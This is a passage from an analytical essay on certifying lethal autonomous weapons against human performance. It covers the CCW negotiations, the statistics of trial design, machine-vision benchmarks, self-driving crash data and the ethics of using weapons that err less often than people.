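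A legal review does not compare the weapon with human performance either. A weapon can be less accurate than a good pilot and still be lawful, and a poisoned projectile would be illegal no matter how rarely it hit the wrong person. Accuracy matters to the review only insofar as the weapon needs it to comply with the law. For example, a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians may be unlawful in a town but acceptable on the open sea.

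Some lawyers would nevertheless build human control around these reviews. Zamani, in the Lieber Institute article, argues that meaningful human control works better as a framework of rules and procedures than as a battlefield standard. He wants stringent, regular reviews under Article 36, along with safeguards that developers add before deployment. He notes that remote control can also fail, as it frequently did with Russia's Uran-9 combat robot in Syria. His position is close to Cummings's, except that he sees advance checks as a way to exercise human control and she offers them as an alternative to it.

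### What states agreed in Geneva

Zamani's view fits the recent talks better than Cummings's does. Since 2024 the CCW's expert group has worked from a "rolling text", a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised after each round. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate, according to Reaching Critical Will. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated December 18, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", along with legal reviews and testing.

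Several of its measures resemble the conditions that Cummings would have people set in advance. States should limit the types of targets, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. They should also ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its mission without human intervention, including by learning in the field. A separate part covers testing in realistic simulations, new reviews after significant modifications, and steps against automation bias, the subject of Cummings's 2004 paper.

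The tests in the draft have no pass mark. They are meant to ensure that commanders and operators understand what the weapon can do, where it fails and what effects to expect. The draft mostly uses "should" rather than "must" for these measures, and it does not call for comparing the weapon's performance with a human's.

Supporters of stricter rules have pushed for more demanding technical requirements without giving up on human control. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch objected in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that the draft no longer required a weapon's effects to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The July draft restored similar wording, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC described the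 draft's rules on testing and reliability as essential to making human control meaningful.

The ICRC also doubts, with good reason, that recognition is enough. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use before the strike. A weapon might correctly identify the bus and still attack a civilian object, because the bus's legal status had changed. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, and to forbid their use against people, who may be wounded or trying to surrender. Cummings's strategic layer explicitly allows a person as a target. Her demand that a weapon respond to emergent events might cover a soldier who raises his hands, but the bus's return to civilian use would not change how it looks.

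The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. Robert in den Bosch told a preparatory meeting the following week that the report requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law, and includes measures to reduce risk over a weapon's whole life, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The word "meaningful" was already missing from the December draft. During the September session, two civil society groups held an event whose title, as listed by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, included the phrase "Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

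Hours before the adoption, according to another United Nations transcript, in den Bosch clarified the group's description of an autonomous weapon in a way that bears directly on Cummings's distinction between static and dynamic targets. The group understood the description to cover a weapon that is given a category of targets and determines which objects to attack. That differs from an attack whose planners have themselves picked out a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation. Whether people or the weapon selected the specific targets is a better dividing line than whether the targets move, because a tank formation can keep moving and still be the one the planners chose.

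States agree on less than the list of measures suggests. Türkiye stated for the record that the wording on control and human judgment sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct human control. It also said that nothing in the report should require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. Russia accepted human control as an important means of obeying the law, but wanted each state to decide on its forms and methods. Both positions leave room for a national certificate but would make an international one difficult, because foreign inspectors could hardly judge a weapon's performance without seeing how its owner had tested it.

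In November the full conference took up the report. After five days of talks, the treaty's 128 parties agreed to "launch the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". The conference's president, Julien Thöni, said the process should determine which weapons international humanitarian law can forbid and which states can regulate instead.

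The November decision sets the timetable but leaves the drafters to decide how to balance control, judgment and testing. Cummings's performance standard could be included as a condition on the weapons that states choose to regulate. Its supporters would first have to persuade governments to accept outside review of their test results, and these governments will not yet promise to negotiate.

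## Whether a weapon can be proved better than a human, and what would follow

Opening test results to outside review would achieve little if the tests couldn't show whether a weapon performs better than a human. Cummings would require a weapon to outperform people at identifying the target, responding to unexpected events and respecting the rules of engagement. But she says engineers can't yet test for this, because they can't predict when image-recognition software will mislabel something or how it will behave in conditions nobody foresaw.

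Identification is the easiest of the three to measure, because each trial has a right answer. Testers would find it harder to score a weapon's response to a soldier who may or may not be surrendering, and the rules of engagement change from one operation to the next.

### How many trials it would take

If people misidentify 1 target in 100, a weapon that is no better than they are has at most a 99 percent chance of getting any one trial right. Its chance of getting all of *n* independent trials right is at most 0.99 to the power of *n*, which falls below 5 percent at 299 trials. A weapon that completes 299 trials without a mistake has therefore shown, with 95 percent confidence, that its error rate is lower than the human one. If it makes one mistake, it needs 473 trials to show the same thing. If people misidentify only 1 target in 1,000, the weapon needs about 3,000 trials without a mistake.

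These are the smallest trials that would suffice, and good weapons would often fail them. The last column below shows how often a weapon with half the human error rate would pass.

| Human error rate | Mistakes allowed | Trials needed | Chance that a weapon twice as good passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 1 in 100 | 5 | 1,049 | 57% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | about 3,000 | 22% |

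A military could run a thousand trials, since it can test recognition by flying the sensor past real vehicles without firing anything. The assumptions behind the arithmetic are harder to satisfy.

The trials have to be independent and resemble the war in which the weapon will be used. Photographing one tank 299 times in the same desert doesn't provide 299 independent trials. If the weapon might behave differently in snow, at dusk or in a town, each setting needs its own series of trials, and nobody can list all the settings in advance. A weapon that errs once in 1,000 ordinary encounters may also err every time after an enemy learns which paint or netting confuses it.

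A software update creates what is, for statistical purposes, a new weapon, so trials of the old version provide only limited evidence about it. Repeated testing also makes it more likely that some version will pass by luck. If a manufacturer submits ten versions that are all only as good as people, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will get through 299 trials without a mistake.

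The human error rate of 1 in 100 is invented. The Black Hawk accident over Iraq can't supply a real one, because a rate also requires the number of aircraft that pilots identified correctly. To measure one, testers would have to put crews through the same trials as the weapon. If the crews made 3 mistakes in 300, their true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.9 percent, so the benchmark for the weapon would be very imprecise.

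Finally, a weapon can easily achieve a low rate of wrongful attacks by rarely attacking. A certificate would therefore also need to state how often the weapon fails to attack genuine targets, and somebody would have to decide how many missed tanks to accept in order to avoid hitting one civilian truck. That is a moral and military choice, which more trials can't settle.

### What machines can now see

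In 2019, Cummings illustrated bad machine vision mainly with an experiment that Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) described in *Strike (with) a Pose*. They placed detailed 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus and a fire truck, at random angles and distances against a plain background, and tested whether a Google image classifier could identify them. For the typical object, the classifier was right about 3 percent of the time. Rotating an object by as little as 8 degrees could turn a right answer into a wrong one.

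Extra training helped only with familiar objects. After Alcorn and colleagues trained another classifier on the odd poses, its error rate on the same objects fell from 99.7 to 6.7 percent, but it was still 89.2 percent on objects it hadn't trained on. A weapon with the same limitation could recognize the tank used in its test but miss an enemy's new one.

The experiment was a fair warning in 2019, but it didn't compare machines with people, and battlefield vehicles don't appear at random angles. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They showed rotated objects to people and machines and offered two possible names for each. With unlimited time, people chose correctly 98.9 percent of the time, while the best of five conventional vision networks scored 70.1 percent. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash,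 a general-purpose model, nearly matched people at 97.7 percent. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the networks, because the researchers had picked about half of the rotated images for having fooled a similar network.

Ollikka and colleagues also flashed the images for 40 or 150 milliseconds, and people's accuracy on the rotated objects dropped toward that of the networks. This supports Cummings's insistence on "similar circumstances". A weapon might recognize a target less accurately than an analyst who can study a picture but more accurately than a pilot who only glimpses it, so certifiers would have to state which of them the weapon had outperformed.

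Newer tests suggest that consistency is now a bigger problem than average accuracy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 AI models 544 questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. When they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question, their average fell to 85.8 percent. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of all wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less there than on text.

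These figures don't give a weapon's failure rate, because Kelly and colleagues built their exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and asking a chatbot to count steaming coffee mugs is very different from identifying a tank. But the drop matters for designing a certificate, because testers who showed a weapon each scene only once could record a score of 97 percent without learning that its answers change when the camera moves slightly.

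Models in mid-2026 had even more trouble with tasks that require looking back and forth across an image. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), the best of six models, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85 problems, while three people averaged 96.1 percent. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a November test with 2,876 questions, also reports consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that people find easy. Cummings's 2019 example is out of date, but her broader doubt about machine vision has held up better than most claims about AI from that year.

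### The lesson from self-driving cars

Militaries rarely publish their weapons' failures, so in February 2026 Cummings turned to self-driving cars, whose American operators must report crashes to a federal regulator. Using California data from 2023, she divided the crashes into four groups:

- **Possible false detections, 50 percent.** The car brakes hard for an obstacle that isn't there, and the driver behind runs into it.
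- **Unexpected actions by others, 33 percent.** Someone does something the car fails to anticipate.
- **Missed detections, 10 percent.** The car fails to register something real, such as a pole, a gate or a flooded road.
- **Planning mistakes, 7 percent.** The car perceives the scene correctly and chooses a bad path, for instance around a cyclist.

The largest group contains only "possible" false detections, which Cummings infers from the fact that other vehicles had struck the self-driving cars from behind in half of the crashes, against about 30 percent of crashes among human drivers. That share can rise even if the cars are hit from behind no more often than human drivers, because it also rises when they avoid other kinds of crashes. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 30 of them from behind. A car that was hit from behind exactly as often, but avoided 40 of the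 other 70 crashes, would have 60 crashes, half of them from behind.

Cummings's own papers also differ on the number. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), she put crashes caused by missed detections at about 10 percent and wrote that false detections had caused twice as many, or roughly 20 percent. Subtracting the human share of 30 percent from 50 percent also gives 20 percent. She doesn't explain the difference between her papers, and the lower figure is easier to defend.

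Her best evidence is a single accident in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car braked and struck her, then lost track of her and pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. According to Cummings, its software had predicted a collision at least seven seconds earlier, but the car still sped up. A weapon could fail similarly if it identified its target correctly and then lost track of a person who had moved out of view.

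The self-driving car industry had anticipated missed detections and planning mistakes, but the two largest groups of crashes emerged only after the cars were on real roads. Cummings concludes that militaries that test weapons only in simulation may never discover their most dangerous failures, so she wants governments to pay for physical test ranges, perhaps together with companies. This is sound advice, though even a good range is a poor substitute for a real city. She acknowledges that the public has been bearing the risk of testing self-driving cars and rejects testing weapons that way, so weapons would reach the battlefield with far less real-world testing than the cars have had.

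The newest driving data count against her more pessimistic claims. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, studied about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo itself reports 841 fewer crashes with injuries over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had, according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026). Waymo calls this an 82 percent reduction, which implies about 185 such crashes, against about 1,026 expected for human drivers. It also claims 95 percent fewer serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

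Comparing autonomous vehicles with human drivers calls for caution because crash data on the vehicles are much harder to sort through, as Hughes (2026) points out in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*. An average can also hide worse results in particular places, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singled out Austin as an exception. Still, an independent study and Waymo's own count both indicate that its cars are safer than human drivers by a wide margin.

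In February, Cummings called any claim that AI drives better than people false, because remote staff help every "self-driving" car when it gets confused. That is a good reason not to give the software all the credit, but it doesn't make the roads any less safe, and a regulator should certify the whole system, including the remote staff. Her argument is stronger for weapons, because an enemy can jam the link to the remote staff and, as Cummings notes, weapons move too fast for people to supervise them properly.

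Waymo's cars show that a machine, with some human help, can do a dangerous task in the open world better than people can, and that researchers can measure the difference. Measuring it took tens of millions of miles of driving and good records of human crashes. No weapon has a comparable record, and a weapon would also face enemies trying to make it fail, whereas other drivers aren't trying to make a Waymo crash.

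### Her call to prohibit generative AI in weapons

The 2025 paper, which Cummings presented at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, is stricter than anything she proposed in 2019. She calls for a ban on using generative AI, which produces text, images or audio, to "control, direct, guide or govern any weapon". The ban would last until engineers can predict hallucinations (outputs the model has made up) and developers have access to real-world test facilities. She wouldn't allow generative AI even to assist a human operator, since a stream of false information would overwhelm the operator and encourage automation bias. She disclosed that when the conference accepted the paper, she was an adviser to the privacy and civil liberties committee of Palantir, a company that sells AI to militaries.

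Much of her evidence concerns GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. She cites studies in which it produced a successful plan in about 12 percent of attempts and a successful route in 10 to 15 percent, and others that found it weak at mathematics and common sense. She chose GPT-4 because it had the most published research. That is a reasonable academic practice, but it is a bad way to judge a technology that changes every few months.

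The claim about mathematics is the most outdated. Kelly and colleagues open their paper with a gold-medal performance at the world programming finals and a formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The website for SimpleBench, which tests common sense with trick questions about everyday situations, once carried the claim that ordinary people outscored every model. Its nine human participants averaged 83.7 percent and Claude Fable reached 81.9, and the claim is now crossed out. The old planning scores and hallucination rates also come from models that no weapons developer would choose today.

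Cummings also misattributed a figure in 2026, when she wrote that GPT-4 reaches at most 53 percent on spatial reasoning. In her 2025 paper, she correctly attributed that figure to programs that draw pictures from text, such as DALL-E and Stable Diffusion.

Her concern about predicting failures holds up better. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) describes a test in which models estimated how many of 100 new visual questions of a given kind they would answer correctly. In the main test, their estimates picked out the harder of two kinds of question 52 percent of the time, barely better than chance, but the average of the other models picked it out 94 percent of the time. A model's own estimates seem to be a poor guide to its visual weaknesses, but outsiders can roughly forecast them. Such forecasts are close to what Cummings asks for. She accepts that nobody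 can eliminate hallucinations and wants to know which conditions make them likely, so that a car entering a dark tunnel, for example, could turn up its headlights.

Her ban would also cover fewer weapons than readers might assume. Cummings writes that most AI in weapons today follows fixed rules. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, argue that the debate over autonomous weapons and the debate over the safety of the most advanced AI models concern different problems. A missile that homes in on radar signals, for example, doesn't need such a model.

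The ban mostly fits her opposition to bans, because it is temporary and ends when engineers meet a technical condition. One could see it as her certification rule applied to a whole class of technology that has failed the test. But in 2019 she required only that a weapon outperform people, and in 2025 she also required that it fail predictably. A generative system that made half as many mistakes as a trained crew would therefore remain forbidden if nobody could foresee when it would make them. The added requirement improves on the original standard, because commanders can keep a weapon away from situations in which they know it fails.

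Her 2026 paper is harder to reconcile with it. She rejects a ban on AI in weapons as impractical, since the same AI runs smart-home devices and plans routes for commercial aircraft. This objection is weak, because states forbid the use of chlorine as a weapon and still put it in drinking water. If it held, it would also defeat her own ban, because generative AI has many civilian uses too.

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons, saying that today's models are not reliable enough. Its reason is close to Cummings's, but she wants a rule that covers every company's products, and the refusal covers only Anthropic's.

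In the 2026 paper, Cummings also repeats her call for "meaningful human certification" and complains that the US government has significantly cut its staff for testing and evaluating AI. She gives no figures. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size, though that office oversees all major weapons, not just those with AI. Cummings wants the United Nations, NATO and interested countries to develop test protocols in America's place. The cuts hurt her proposal more than any philosophical objection does, because the existing testing rules depend on capable people to carry them out.

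### Would a better weapon have to be used?

If a weapon passes anyway, Cummings argues, militaries would be obliged to use it, and a commander who knows how often people err would act more ethically by launching it. The law partly supports her, because attackers must take all feasible precautions to spare civilians when choosing their weapons. If an attack is going ahead regardless, and the only choice is between a crew and a machine that kills fewer bystanders, choosing the crew is hard to defend.

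The commander can often wait or call off the attack. A military could also use the software to check the crew's judgment instead of replacing it. Ollikka and colleagues found that people and vision networks make different mistakes, even when the people are rushed, so each might catch some of the other's. Suppose a crew wrongly takes 1 civilian vehicle in 100 for a target, and the machine 1 in 200. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong about the same vehicle only once in 20,000 cases. Real mistakes would overlap more, and requiring both to agree would let more genuine targets escape. The crew would also have to decide before seeing the machine's answer, or automation bias would undermine the check. Where there is time for this, being better than people at identification isn't enough to justify letting a machine work alone.

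A certificate also covers only the error rate per attack, but the harm to civilians depends on the total number of mistakes. If crews make 1,000 strikes and 1 percent hit the wrong target, they make 10 mistakes. A weapon with half the error rate that makes three times as many strikes makes 15. Such an increase in strikes is plausible, because autonomous weapons need fewer crews and, as the critics in Oliverio's report warned, AI can propose targets faster than people can check them. Cummings recognizes part of this danger when she worries that accurate weapons could make diplomacy less attractive. Some of the additional strikes might shorten a war, so more mistakes in one month would not necessarily mean more over the whole war. Still, whether there is a duty to use the safer weapon depends on how many attacks it makes possible as well as on its error rate.

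Other critics would object even if the total fell, because they think a machine cannot understand what it means to end a life, and that letting one decide to kill a person violates that person's dignity. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller replies that they are comparing machines with an idealized soldier who sees clearly, reasons calmly and never acts out of hatred or panic, while real soldiers are often frightened and biased, and sometimes cruel. Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic, who study the ethics of war, answer that Heller is hard on human beings and too trusting of technology. They also argue that organizing killing as a technical process makes it easier to treat people as objects and weakens the restraint of those who run the process.

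Heller is right that there is little dignity in dying because a terrified nineteen-year-old misread a gesture, and most victims would presumably prefer not to be killed at all. His reply works well against anyone who assumes that human killing is normally thoughtful, but it is less convincing as a case for autonomous weapons, because the flawed people he describes would also write the software, choose the targets and decide when the tests were good enough. Soldiers can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd. A certified weapon that correctly identified everyone in the crowd and followed its rules of engagement exactly would carry out the order, and Cummings's tests would count that as a success.

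The dignity objection has little force when the target is a radar or an empty tank. An obligation to use the better weapon is therefore most plausible for attacks on objects in places with few civilians, where the tests are also easiest to trust. It is least plausible where the weapon would choose which people to kill.
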